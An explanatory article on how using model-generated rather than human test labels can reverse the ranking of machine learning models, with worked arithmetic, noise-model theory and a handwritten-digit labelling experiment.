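# Do accuracy gains from synthetic labels hold up against human labels? How the source of test labels can reverse rankings of training targets

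## Label sources, training targets and what a ranking reversal is

In supervised machine learning, a program, or model, learns a task from examples that come with the desired answer, called a label. The label might be "spam" for an email, "malignant" for a photograph of a mole, or "the first reply is better" for a pair of chatbot replies. Developers train the model on some of the labelled examples, then run it on the rest and count how often its output matches the label. The labels the model learns from are called training labels, and the labels its output is compared with are called test labels.

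Human annotators used to supply most training and test labels, but models increasingly do. *Large Language Models for Data Annotation and Synthesis* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an arrangement in which an annotator model, typically a large language model, turns raw data into annotations, and a task learner, which may be far smaller, learns from them. The annotator can label the held-back examples just as cheaply, so developers often use it for the test labels too. The resulting score measures how closely the learner reproduces the annotator's labels. It may not show how often the learner gives the answer a person would give, and two methods can rank in one order on the annotator's labels and in the opposite order on human labels.

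A label source is whoever or whatever produced a label. A synthetic label comes from a model or an automatic procedure. A human reference label is the label that human annotators give an item, usually by majority, when a test uses it as the standard. That standard is a choice, and people can get an item wrong or, as *Keeping Humans in the Loop* (2024) cautions, make correlated errors. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) give the example of a digit that its writer meant as a 7 but most onlookers read as a 1.

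### Labels and scores

A hard label names one class. It is also called "one-hot" because it can be written as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking the class. A soft label spreads probability over several classes. If five of six annotators read a smudged digit as a 7 and one reads it as a 1, the hard label by majority vote is 7, while the soft label gives 0.83 to 7 and 0.17 to 1.

A model's training target is defined by the source and the form of the labels it learns to reproduce. Comparisons of targets can easily change both at once. For example, a developer who compares a model trained on a classifier's probabilities with one trained on people's majority votes can't tell whether the source or the form mattered. Training a third model on people's soft labels would separate the two.

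A small invented example shows how the usual scores work. A person and a language model each sort the same 100 customer messages into complaints and everything else. They agree on 15 complaints and 65 other messages. Of the remaining 20 messages, 15 are marked as complaints only by the language model and 5 only by the person.

Accuracy is the share of items on which an output matches the reference label. The language model's accuracy is 80% when the person's labels are the reference. A program that always answers "not a complaint" is also 80% accurate, because the person labeled only 20 of the 100 items as complaints.

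F1 distinguishes these two. It is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Precision is the share of marked messages that are complaints according to the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's complaints that were marked. The language model has a precision of 0.50 (15 of 30) and a recall of 0.75 (15 of 20), so its F1 is 0.60. The program that never marks a complaint has an F1 of 0. Where every class matters, researchers average the F1 of each class. This average, called macro-F1, is 0.73 for the language model.

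Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects agreement for chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed share of agreement and pₑ is the share expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each class. For two classes, the chance term in *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* is equivalent to multiplying the two raters' shares for each class and adding the products. The language model calls 30% of the messages complaints and the person 20%, so pₑ = 0.30 × 0.20 + 0.70 × 0.80 = 0.62, and κ = (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.47. As *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* explains, a value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Negative values mean less agreement than expected by chance. The program that never marks a complaint scores 0. Many papers describe κ values in words,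 using a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, on which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and anything above 0.80 is "almost perfect". Landis and Koch based these cut-offs on their own opinion.

All three figures would be the same if the language model were the reference and the person were being tested, so they can't be the reason for treating the person's labels as correct.

### Where synthetic labels come from

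The oldest common way to make synthetic labels uses an ordinary classifier. For each item, a neural network computes a raw score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. A developer can use these probabilities directly as a soft label, keep only the most probable class, or draw a class at random in proportion to the probabilities. The synthetic labels in the digit study by Pavlovic and colleagues come from such a classifier.

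A language model can instead annotate from written instructions, as a hired worker would. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) had German TikTok comments labelled for hostility towards immigrants using two yes-or-no questions: does the comment refer to immigrants, refugees or immigration policy, and does it portray these groups negatively? A comment counts as hostile only if both answers are yes. Crowdworkers and language models answered the same two questions, so differences between their labels cannot come from being asked different questions.

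Preference labels record which of two outputs is better. Reward models train on these labels to score outputs, and another model uses the scores to improve by trial and error. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) gets the labels by prompting a language model to choose the better of two summaries. A softmax over the probabilities that the model assigns to answering "1" and "2" gives a soft label, such as 0.7 to 0.3. A one-hot label would record only which summary was preferred. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (2025) traces the approach to Bai and colleagues (2022), who trained one reward model on a language model's judgments of harmlessness and people's judgments of helpfulness.

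The last recipe involves no judgement of the item. *Math-Shepherd* (2023) labels a step in the solution of a mathematics problem by having a model finish the solution several times from that step and comparing each final answer with the known correct one. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, give the two standard formulas. Soft estimation sets the label to the share of continuations that reach the right answer. Hard estimation sets it to 1 if at least one continuation does, and to 0 otherwise. If three of eight continuations succeed, the soft label is 0.375 and the hard label is 1. Xie and colleagues object that such a label depends on the model that writes the continuations, whereas the correctness of a step does not. A strong model may correct a wrong step, so that the step gets a good label, and a weak model may start from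 a correct step and make a mistake later.

Cost is the main reason for using any of these. In the TikTok project, a human label cost 8.3 US cents and a label from the language model GPT-5.2 cost about a tenth of a cent. Preference judgements take people longer, and *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) puts the cost of a human one at roughly $1.30. The saving depends on the model, however. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), which studies reviewers' opinions about particular features of a product or service, reports a total cost of £0.41 for an example annotated by three crowdworkers. It estimates that a language model on the researchers' own machines costs at most a quarter of a US cent per example, while the commercial model GPT-5.2 Pro costs about 36 cents, close to the crowdworkers' price.

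Machines also label quickly. In *LLMs for automatic annotation of Mandarin narrative transcripts* (2026), three models accessed over the internet each annotated 64 texts in 10 to 30 minutes, though the whole workflow took 24 hours, against an estimated 69 for fully manual annotation. Hakimi and colleagues add reasons for machine labeling that have little to do with money: hateful material can harm the people who label it, many languages lack qualified annotators, and a team that revises its guidelines can relabel everything at once. Most of these advantages apply to test labels as much as to training labels, so it is tempting to take both from the same source.

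### The two-by-two design

To test how the source of test labels affects a comparison of training targets, an experimenter trains one model on synthetic labels and another on human labels. Both models are then scored on the same test items, once against synthetic labels and once against human labels, which gives four scores.

Suppose we test two models on the 100 customer messages. Model S was trained on other messages that the language model labelled, and model H was trained on the same messages as model S, but with labels from people. The accuracies below are invented.

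| | Test labels from the language model | Test labels from people |
|---|---|---|
| Model S, trained on language-model labels | 86% | 74% |
| Model H, trained on human labels | 77% | 87% |

S scores 9 points higher than H when tested against the language model's labels, but 13 points lower when tested against people's labels. This is a ranking reversal. The models and the messages are the same in both columns.

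The swing in the table comes from the 20 messages that the language model and the person label differently, which form the disagreement set. On the other 80, S is right on 70 and H on 72, and these counts are the same in both columns. In the disagreement set, S matches the language model 16 times and the person 4 times, while H matches the language model 5 times and the person 15 times. S has learned the language model's labeling tendencies, including labeling too many messages as complaints, so it scores higher when the language model also labels the test.

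A model's source gap is its accuracy on synthetic labels minus its accuracy on human labels. The gap is 12 points for S and minus 10 points for H. A source gap does not necessarily reverse the ranking. If S had scored 86% on synthetic labels and 80% on human labels, and H had scored 77% and 78%, the lead of S would have shrunk from 9 points to 2, but S would still have ranked above H. Changing the test labels can therefore preserve an accuracy gain, shrink it, or turn it into a loss. Determining which has happened requires scores for both models on both sets of labels.

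Many published comparisons fill only part of the grid. Hakimi and colleagues call their classifiers human-supervised or LLM-supervised after the source of the training labels and test all of them against one set of human labels, which fills the right-hand column. This shows which training source gives better results against human labels on that task, but not whether the same source would win on synthetic test labels. Filling only the top row, by testing several models trained on synthetic labels against both kinds of test labels, can show a reordering among those models but gives no information about human training labels. The most misleading pair is the diagonal, where each model is tested on labels from its own source. In the invented table, the diagonal values are 86% and 87%, and a reader who saw only those two numbers would call the methods equal.

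Chance can also make two models swap places. A starting number called the seed fixes the random choices made in training, so the same recipe with another seed gives a slightly different score. A swap of half a point between single runs is therefore weak evidence that the label source changed the ranking. *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of photographs of data-centre hardware, does not count a change in order between label sets as a reordering if the models differ by no more than the spread in scores across seeds.

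### Neighbouring kinds of shift

A label-source shift is a change in who or what labels the items while the task stays the same. It can occur between training and test or between two tests. The inputs x keep their distribution, p(x), but the rule that assigns them labels y, p(y|x), changes. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) states the same idea for preference labels, where people and the AI judge choose between two responses by different mechanisms, and bias arises wherever those mechanisms differ for the same prompt and pair of responses.

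The labeller stays the same in two better-known kinds of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the labelling rule does not, as when a complaint classifier trained on emails is used on telephone transcripts. The other is label shift, a name statisticians reserve for a change in class frequencies. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, illustrate it with a pneumonia detector trained on the previous year's data, in which 0.1% of cases are pneumonia. During an outbreak in January, the detector flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia still looks the same on an X-ray, so p(x|y) is constant, but p(y) has changed. According to *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024), label shift is also called "prevalence shift" or "prior probability shift".

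The distinction matters because reweighting the training examples can correct label shift but not label-source shift. Lipton and colleagues estimate how much more or less common each class has become and weight the examples accordingly. A new label source usually changes the class frequencies too. In the invented example, the language model labels 30 messages as complaints and the person labels 20. Reweighting would make these totals match, but the two would still disagree about individual messages, because the person gives a different label to half of the messages the language model labels as complaints.

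The nearest established term is "annotation shift", which comes from medicine. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020) use it in *Causality matters in medical imaging* for cases where the same image would tend to get a different label in each setting, for instance because two hospitals use different grading scales, or because one employs trainees and the other senior radiologists. They see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and suggest that part of the data may need to be relabelled.

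They roughly equate the term with "concept shift", a broader term in the general literature. *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) illustrates concept shift with news stories that count as local or world news depending on where the newspaper is based. The correct label in that example changes with location, whereas in a label-source shift the question stays the same and a different source provides the labels.

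There is no standard vocabulary yet. *How Correct Is Your Answer?* (2026), on the scoring of answers to open questions, compares results across "label sources". Pavlovic and colleagues use "evaluation label shift" for keeping the model and changing the test labels, which is a move along a row of the two-by-two table. They use "training target shift" for keeping the test labels and changing what the model learned from, which is a move down a column. The second term is easy to confuse with "target shift", which Lipton and colleagues give as another name for label shift, the change in class frequencies.

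## What the mathematics says about when a ranking survives

Changing the source of test labels can change a model's score only through the disagreement set, the items that the two sources label differently. Arithmetic on those items gives the largest possible change in a ranking, but the actual change depends on the kind of errors in the synthetic labels.

### The source-gap identity

Let h be a model's answer on an item, s the synthetic label and t the human reference label, all of them hard labels. The model's accuracy on synthetic labels is P(h = s) and its accuracy on human labels is P(h = t). Where s and t agree, the model matches both or neither, so those items add the same amount to each accuracy and cancel in the subtraction. What remains is

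source gap of h = P(h = s, s ≠ t) − P(h = t, s ≠ t)

In the example of the 100 customer messages, the disagreement set alone gives a gap of 16 − 4 = 12 points for model S and 5 − 15 = −10 points for model H, the same gaps as the full scores. *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels* (Toner and Storkey, 2024) gives an extreme example with eight pictures from a web-scraped collection of chihuahuas, four of which are actually muffins. A classifier that recognises every picture correctly is 100% accurate on the true labels and 50% accurate on the scraped labels, a source gap of −50 points.

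For a comparison, what counts is the margin, meaning the accuracy of model A minus the accuracy of model B. Subtracting one model's gap from the other's gives

margin on synthetic labels − margin on human labels = source gap of A − source gap of B

For S and H, the left side is 9 − (−13) and the right side is 12 − (−10), both 22 points. Two models with the same source gap have the same margin on both sets of labels, however many synthetic labels are wrong. The ranking can reverse only if the model that leads on synthetic labels has the larger source gap. With three or more classes, that model can have the larger gap without matching more synthetic labels in the disagreement set, if it matches fewer human labels there.

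The change in the margin also has a ceiling. An item on which A and B give the same answer adds equally to both gaps and drops out. On any other item in the disagreement set, a model contributes +1 if it matches s, −1 if it matches t and 0 if it matches neither, so the two contributions differ by at most 2. Hence

change in margin ≤ 2 × P(s ≠ t, and A and B give different answers)

If A leads by 9 points on synthetic labels, it still leads on human labels as long as fewer than 4.5% of the items have both conflicting labels and different answers from the two models. Items that both models answer the same way can't affect the ranking.

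With only two classes, the rule is exact, because a model that misses one label in the disagreement set must match the other. Let a be the part of A's margin over B that comes from items where the label sources agree, and let d be how many more synthetic labels A matches than B in the disagreement set, as a share of all items. A's total margin is a + d on synthetic labels and a − d on human labels, so the ranking reverses exactly when d is larger than a in absolute value. For S and H, a is −2 points (70 correct answers against 72) and d is 11, so S leads by 9 points on synthetic labels and trails by 13 on human labels.

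These results follow in a few steps from the definition of accuracy, and similar ones appear in the theory of domain adaptation, which studies how a model trained in one setting performs in another. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) bounds a model's error in the new setting by its error in the old one plus a term for the difference in inputs and a term for the difference in labelling. Under a label-source shift the inputs stay the same, and for hard labels the labelling term is the size of the disagreement set. Tian's *Lecture 2* (2024) gives a version for a classifier trained on the old labels. That classifier's error on the new labels exceeds the best available classifier's by at most twice the labelling difference, plus a term that shrinks as the training set grows. As above, the factor of 2 arises because changing the labels can raise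 one classifier's error while lowering the other's. With a disagreement set of 20%, this bound allows a shift of 40 percentage points. The source-gap bound is tighter because it leaves out the items on which the two models agree.

### Errors spread evenly at random

Researchers who study flawed labels usually call the trusted labels "clean" and the flawed ones "noisy". Here the human reference labels count as clean. In the simplest model of error, the labeller mislabels each item with the same probability η, and a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the other K − 1 classes.

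Take a model with accuracy A on human labels. When it is right, it matches the synthetic label if the labeller made no error, which has probability 1 − η. When it is wrong, it matches only if the labeller happened to make the same mistake, which has probability η/(K − 1). Together,

accuracy on synthetic labels = (1 − η)A + η(1 − A)/(K − 1)

This is a straight line in A with slope 1 − ηK/(K − 1). The slope is positive as long as η is below (K − 1)/K, which is 50% for two classes and 90% for ten. Then the model that is better on human labels is also better on synthetic ones, but its lead is smaller there because its source gap is lower than the other model's.

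Toner and Storkey checked the formula on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, after changing 36% of the labels at random. They trained a network and measured its accuracy on both clean and noisy labels after each pass through the data. The points fell almost exactly on the predicted line. At that error rate, the gap between two models shrinks to 60% of its original size, so models that score 95% and 90% on clean labels score 61% and 58% on noisy ones. With two classes and 40% error, the gap shrinks to a fifth. The better model still ranks higher in principle, but a test set large enough to detect the original gap may be too small to detect the smaller one.

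Uniform error below the threshold is also the only kind that preserves the order of every pair of models on every possible dataset, as Toner and Storkey prove. Their proof starts with a dataset that repeats a single item, so that a model amounts to a guess at one class. If people always choose the same class for this item, all the other guesses tie on human labels. They must then tie on synthetic labels too, so the labeller has to spread its errors evenly over the wrong classes. If people choose every class equally often, all guesses tie, so the error rate must be the same for every class. A last step, with many items, shows that the error rate must also be the same for every item. A particular pair of models may well keep its order under other patterns of error.

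### Errors that depend on the class

A labeller may be more reliable on one class than on another. In the customer-message example, the language model wrongly marks 15 messages as complaints but misses only 5 complaints. In the next model of error, the chance of an error depends on the class that people assign to the item, but is the same for every item within a class.

That is enough to reverse a ranking by accuracy. Suppose people label 1,000 items, 500 positive and 500 negative, and the synthetic labeller changes a random 30% of the positives to negatives. Model 1 is right on 90% of the items people labelled positive and 70% of those they labelled negative. Model 2 is right on 70% and 88%, respectively.

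| Human label / synthetic label | Items | Model 1 matches human label | Model 1 matches synthetic label | Model 2 matches human label | Model 2 matches synthetic label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive / positive | 350 | 315 | 315 | 245 | 245 |
| Positive / negative | 150 | 135 | 15 | 105 | 45 |
| Negative / negative | 500 | 350 | 350 | 440 | 440 |
| All items | 1,000 | 800 | 680 | 790 | 730 |

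Model 1 beats Model 2 by 80% to 79% on human labels but loses by 68% to 73% on synthetic ones. The whole change comes from the middle row, the disagreement set, where people label every item positive and the synthetic labeller labels every item negative. Model 2 answers "negative" on more of these items than Model 1, so it scores higher on them under synthetic labels. The source gaps are −12 points for Model 1 and −6 for Model 2, and the 6-point difference turns Model 1's 1-point lead into a 5-point deficit.

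*Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) gives the general reason. When the chance of a wrong label depends only on an item's true class, the best classifiers for noisy and clean labels differ only in their threshold, the probability at which they start to answer "positive". In the example, an item that 60% of people would call positive gets a positive synthetic label only 42% of the time, so the best guess at that label is "negative". The threshold rises from 50% to about 71%.

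Some measures are immune to this. Balanced accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on positives and its accuracy on negatives. Let α be the share of synthetic positives that people call negative, and β the share of synthetic negatives that people call positive. If the errors are random within each class, a little algebra gives

balanced accuracy on synthetic labels − ½ = (1 − α − β) × (balanced accuracy on human labels − ½)

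As with uniform error, this relationship is linear, and it preserves the order of any two models as long as α + β is below 1. In the example, α is 0 and β is 150/650, or 0.23. Balanced accuracies of 80% and 79% on human labels become 73.1% and 72.3% on synthetic labels, so Model 1 stays ahead.

Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015) prove in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* that a developer can optimise balanced error (1 minus balanced accuracy) without knowing how often the labeller errs. The same holds for AUC, the chance that a model scores a random positive above a random negative. In a poster on the work, Menon and colleagues call both measures "corruption-immune" and add that other measures, such as the F-score, require known error rates.

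The same relabelling can reverse a ranking by F1. On human labels, a model that is right on 90% of positives and 60% of negatives has an F1 of 0.783, just above the 0.778 of a model that is right on 70% of positives and 90% of negatives. On the synthetic labels, the first model scores 0.630 and the second 0.653. A labeller that favours one class can therefore reverse a comparison that reports only accuracy or F1. Balanced accuracy can be reported as well without collecting more data.

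### Errors that depend on the item

Balanced accuracy no longer protects a ranking when label errors concentrate on particular items within a class. A language model that misreads sarcasm, for example, will mislabel sarcastic complaints and few others. Such errors, called instance-dependent label errors, can reverse rankings on any of the measures above. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) similarly warns that evaluation by LLM judges, which are language models that grade other models' outputs, can become biased or unstable when the judge performs unevenly across the test set.

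A small amount of such error can reverse a ranking. Suppose model A is wrong on 100 of 1,000 items and model B is wrong on 120 others. The two classes are equally common, and each model's mistakes are split equally between them. On human labels, A leads by 90% to 88%. Suppose also that the synthetic labeller matches the human labels except on B's 120 mistakes, each of which it repeats with probability 0.4. On average, 48 of the 1,000 synthetic labels are then wrong, so B leads by 92.8% to 85.2% on the synthetic labels.

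An error rate of 4.8% has turned a 2-point lead into a 7.6-point deficit. This 9.6-point shift is the most the source-gap bound allows, because A and B give different answers on every item in the disagreement set. Balanced accuracy and F1 reverse by the same amount, since both equal accuracy when the classes and mistakes are this evenly balanced. If the labeller always made the same mistakes as B, B would have a perfect score on any measure.

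Toner and Storkey have a formula for this effect, and it is a close published counterpart to the source-gap identity. They let the error rate vary from item to item but still assume that wrong labels fall evenly on the other classes. Their result implies that noisy labels rank models from lowest to highest on the quantity

human error rate + Cov(g, e) / ((K − 1)/K − η)

Here g is the model's chance of being right on an item, e is the labeller's error rate on that item, and η is the average of e. The covariance Cov(g, e) is positive if the model tends to be right where the labeller tends to be wrong. In the example, A's error rate rises from 10% against human labels to 11.1% against the labeller's, because A is right on items that the labeller tends to get wrong. B's error rate falls from 12% to 2.7% because B fails on those items too.

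If the covariance is zero for both models, their ranking stays the same even though the error rate varies. Toner and Storkey doubt that this condition holds for models trained on the noisy labels, because such models may have learned where the errors are. The doubt is stronger when one model was trained on the synthetic labeller's output and the other on human labels. Only the first could learn to imitate the labeller's errors, so the two models' source gaps are likely to differ.

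### What theorems about the best classifier leave open

Several theorems seem to give stronger guarantees than this. In *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2020) prove that the classifier with the highest accuracy on noisy labels also has the highest accuracy on clean ones. The result holds if label errors depend only on the true class, every class keeps its own label more often than it receives any other single label, and some available classifier is perfect on the clean labels. The perfect classifier then scores 1 minus the label error rate on the noisy labels, and no other classifier can score higher.

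The reversal between Model 1 and Model 2 satisfies all these assumptions if a perfect classifier is also available, which would score 85% on the synthetic labels, ahead of both. The theorem identifies the best classifier but does not rank the others. Chen and colleagues also bound a classifier's error on clean labels. The bound is the classifier's shortfall from the highest possible noisy accuracy, divided by the smallest difference between the chance that a class keeps its label and the chance that it gets a particular wrong one. Here that difference is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Model 1 is 17 points short and Model 2 is 12 points short, so their errors on human labels could be as high as 42.5% and 30%. Their true errors are 20% and 21%, and the bound is informative only for classifiers close to the highest noisy accuracy.

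Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan (2016), in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, extend the idea to errors that vary by item. They consider two classes and assume that the labeller flips an item's label with probability f, whichever label it has. This probability may differ between items but is always below one half. If people would call an item positive with probability q, the noisy label is positive with probability f + q(1 − 2f), which is above one half exactly when q is. The best guess for each item is therefore the same under both sets of labels. So a method that approaches the best possible accuracy on noisy labels also approaches the best possible accuracy on clean labels, provided it can choose from a rich enough set of classifiers.

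Here too, two imperfect models can still swap ranks. The example with models A and B meets the condition, since no flip probability exceeds 0.4, and a perfect classifier would score 95.2% on the synthetic labels, ahead of B's 92.8%. Menon and colleagues show that a classifier's shortfall from the best possible accuracy on clean labels is at most its shortfall on noisy labels divided by 1 − 2f, where f is the largest flip probability. For B, this limit is 2.4 points divided by 0.2, or 12 points, which equals its error rate on the human labels.

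The 2016 result holds only for a threshold of one half, so it does not carry over to balanced error or the F-score. Suppose people would call one item positive with probability 10% and another with probability 25%, and the labeller flips the first with probability 30% and never flips the second. Their chances of a positive synthetic label are then 34% and 25%, which reverses their order. A cut-off between 10% and 25% on the human probabilities would mark only the second item positive, but no cut-off on the synthetic probabilities can do so. AUC has the same problem because it depends on the order of items. Menon and colleagues recover the result for AUC by adding conditions, chiefly that errors are more common on items people are less certain about. They consider this plausible for human annotators, who make more mistakes on harder items.

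These theorems explain how a model can be more accurate than the labels it learned from. Chen and colleagues describe a toy problem with eight possible inputs, where each label is wrong with probability one quarter. With eight training examples, a classifier that fits all of them learns the wrong labels too and is 75% accurate on clean labels. With 32 examples, the correct labels outnumber the wrong ones at each input, so the classifier learns the correct ones and is 100% accurate. In the 2016 experiments, Menon and colleagues trained two methods to tell handwritten 6s from 7s. About 30% of the training labels were wrong, with errors concentrated near the border between the classes, but the methods still reached about 94% and 96% accuracy on clean test labels.

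The outvoting works only if the labeller would sometimes label the same input correctly. Toner and Storkey call errors "class-preserving" if they leave every item's most likely label unchanged. If a wolf is more likely to be labelled "dog" than "wolf", the condition fails, and more data will only train the model to label wolves as dogs.

Many synthetic labellers break the condition because they give an item the same label every time. Examples are a classifier that always outputs its most probable class and a language model that answers without random sampling. On each item in the disagreement set, such a labeller's label differs from the human reference label with probability 1. Drawing labels at random from a classifier's probabilities helps only where the class that people prefer is also the most probable one. When the labeller is fixed, a classifier gets the highest accuracy on synthetic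 labels by copying the labeller, including its mistakes.

### Choosing between models on flawed labels

In *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021) show a reversal in the ranking of two image classifiers. They used CIFAR10H, a set of 10,000 small photographs in ten classes with about 51 human annotations per image, and simulated instance-dependent errors in 40% of both the training and the validation labels. One classifier had first learned from unlabeled images. The other used co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each learns from the examples the other fits most easily.

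| | Noisy labels | Clean labels | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trained without labels | 46.5% | 65.8% | −19.3 points |
| Co-teaching | 45.9% | 69.9% | −24.0 points |

A developer with only the noisy labels would have picked the classifier that is 4.1 points worse. Uniform errors at the same rate would not have reversed the ranking. For ten classes and 40% error, the formula predicts noisy accuracies of about 41.0% for the pre-trained classifier and 43.3% for co-teaching, which ranks them correctly. Because of the pattern of the errors, both scored higher than predicted, the pre-trained classifier by 5.5 points and co-teaching by 2.6. The pre-trained classifier may have reproduced more of the wrong labels, or its own mistakes may have fallen more often on mislabelled images.

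The errors in this case were simulated, and the pre-trained classifier's lead on noisy labels is only 0.6 points, which another training run might erase. The evidence that the noisy labels failed to show a real difference of 4.1 points is stronger than the evidence that they reversed the ranking.

There is also a good deal of evidence that noisy labels can guide a choice. Networks tend to learn general patterns before they memorise individual wrong labels, so developers often stop training when accuracy on held-out validation data stops rising. Toner and Storkey tested whether those validation labels need to be clean. They trained networks on ten datasets with artificial label errors, both uniform and non-uniform, using six loss functions, the formulas that training tries to minimise. In 93% of the combinations, stopping based on noisy labels gave a final accuracy on clean data that was at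 least as high as stopping based on clean labels, or had an overlapping uncertainty range. This criterion is lenient enough to count 53.9% ± 27.9 as level with 75.1% ± 0.9, but most of the pairs are much closer. Toner and Storkey call the success surprising, since their theory guarantees it only for uniform error.

Chen and colleagues found much the same with real label errors instead of simulated ones. On Clothing1M, a set of a million clothing photographs with unreliable labels, they chose models using either 14,000 clean validation labels or 14,000 noisy ones. The chosen models' accuracies on a clean test set differed by a few tenths of a point.

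These successes are compatible with the reversal on CIFAR10H because they involve a different kind of choice. Early stopping compares snapshots of one network trained on one set of labels. If the errors are random within a class, memorising the wrong labels of training items gives no advantage on held-out items, so accuracy on noisy and clean labels tends to fall together. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two training methods, whose models can differ much more in the errors they learn. Toner and Storkey suggest that their findings also support using noisy test labels to compare training algorithms, but choosing when to stop each algorithm does not test that. They also report a failure within a single type of model, the decision tree, which classifies an input through a series of tests on its features. On data with 42% of labels swapped between particular pairs of classes, the tree depth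 chosen by noisy accuracy gave a tree 18 points less accurate on clean labels than the best one. A neural network trained on the same data reached its peak accuracy on both sets of labels at nearly the same time.

Results on medical images are more mixed. *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (Ma, Hou and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary training and ten methods for learning from flawed labels on seven datasets. It reported both the best test accuracy reached during training and the test accuracy at the point that noisy validation labels would select. The table shows some of the results.

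| Dataset and label errors | Method | Best point | Point chosen on noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides, 50% uniform | Ordinary training | 93.8% | 93.0% |
| Tissue slides, 50% instance-dependent | Ordinary training | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| Tissue slides, 50% instance-dependent | T-Revision | 74.1% | 63.4% |
| Tissue slides, 90% instance-dependent | Ordinary training | 20.8% | 11.1% |
| Retinal photographs, real errors | Ordinary training | 61.5% | 59.4% |
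| Retinal photographs, real errors | Co-teaching | 48.2% | 36.9% |
| Chest X-rays, real errors | Ordinary training | 43.1% | 34.3% |

T-Revision estimates how often each class receives each wrong label and corrects for it. Some loss is normal because the best point is chosen using the test labels. Small differences also mean little, since in a few of the benchmark's other results the selected point beats the "best" one, which should be impossible if both come from the same runs. The losses of 9 to 11 points are too large to dismiss on these grounds.

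The table includes two of the benchmark's three datasets with real errors, and in both the label source changes between training and test. Community health workers supplied the noisy labels for the retinal photographs, and an expert consensus supplied the clean ones. For the chest X-rays, an automatic procedure extracted the training labels from radiology reports, while eight radiologists labelled the test images. On the X-rays, noisy validation lowered the score of ordinary training by 8.8 points but did not lower that of VolMinNet, another method that estimates the labeller's error rates.

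## An experiment with the same digits labelled by a model and by people

Pavlovic and colleagues asked people to label images of handwritten digits that a model had already labelled. They then trained small networks on each kind of label and scored every network against both kinds, covering all four combinations of training and test labels.

### How the images got two sets of labels

The images come from Ambiguous-MNIST, a set of hard-to-read digits that Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. They used a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn to compress an image into a short list of numbers and rebuild it from that list. They compressed two different MNIST digits, mixed the lists and rebuilt an image from the mixture. A blend of a 4 and a 9, for example, may look like either.

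Mukhoti and colleagues also used networks to label the images. An ensemble, or group, of ordinary MNIST classifiers gave each image a probability for every class, and they drew several labels at random from those probabilities. To remove junk, they filtered the images by mutual information, which is high when the classifiers' predictions conflict. They then selected images within each class to keep a wide range of ambiguity.

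The PyPI download page, *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, lists 6,000 unique training images with ten labels each, and the software adds faint random noise to every copy. Pavlovic and colleagues loaded the images without the noise and removed 1,392 exact duplicates, leaving 10,608 images. A duplicate in both the training and the test set would have let a network label the test image correctly by remembering it from training. They used the ensemble's whole probability distribution as the synthetic training target and its most probable class as the synthetic test label.

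They chose 2,484 of these images for people to label. To cover the range of difficulty, they first trained a simple network on the synthetic labels and recorded the probability it gave each image's label on each pass through the data. An image was "easy" if this probability stayed above 0.7, "hard" if it stayed below 0.3, and "ambiguous" if it was in between and fluctuated. The final split has 1,738 training images, 373 validation images and 373 test images.

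The human labels came from 480 people in France, Germany and the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. For each image, a person answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits. Pavlovic and colleagues preferred this to a tick-all-that-apply list because survey research shows that people given such a list tend to choose the first plausible option and think less about the rest. They also included three unmistakable digits and discarded the answers of anyone who got any of them wrong. On average, about six people labelled each image.

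Each "yes" counts as 1 and each "unsure" as 0.5. Each person's weights are scaled to add up to one, then averaged over people to give the soft label. Suppose five people say yes only to 7, while a sixth says yes to 7 and is unsure about 1. The sixth person contributes 0.67 to 7 and 0.33 to 1, so the soft label is 0.94 for 7 and 0.06 for 1. Counting "unsure" as 1 instead makes little difference to the results. The hard human label is the class with the most weight. If a person rejects all ten digits, their vote goes to an eleventh class for images that are not digits.

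People's preferred class differed from the synthetic label on about 33% of the images, and Cohen's kappa between the two sets of labels was 0.63. The annotators were unanimous on only 19.5% of the images, but their Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among any number of raters, was 0.835. This calculation leaves out answers that named more than one digit, so it understates how much people disagreed about the most contested images.

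### The reversal

Pavlovic and colleagues trained three small networks on these labels. The simplest has one hidden layer of 128 units, the next has two hidden layers of 256 and 128 units, and the third is LeNet, an early convolutional network that scans an image for local patterns. They trained each network on four targets, with six random seeds per target. The table shows LeNet's average accuracy on the 373 test images.

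| Training target | Synthetic test labels | Human test labels | Source gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic distributions | 87.7% | 60.5% | +27.2 points |
| Human majority labels | 61.4% | 65.3% | −3.9 points |
| Human soft labels ("unsure" = 0.5) | 63.7% | 71.6% | −7.9 points |
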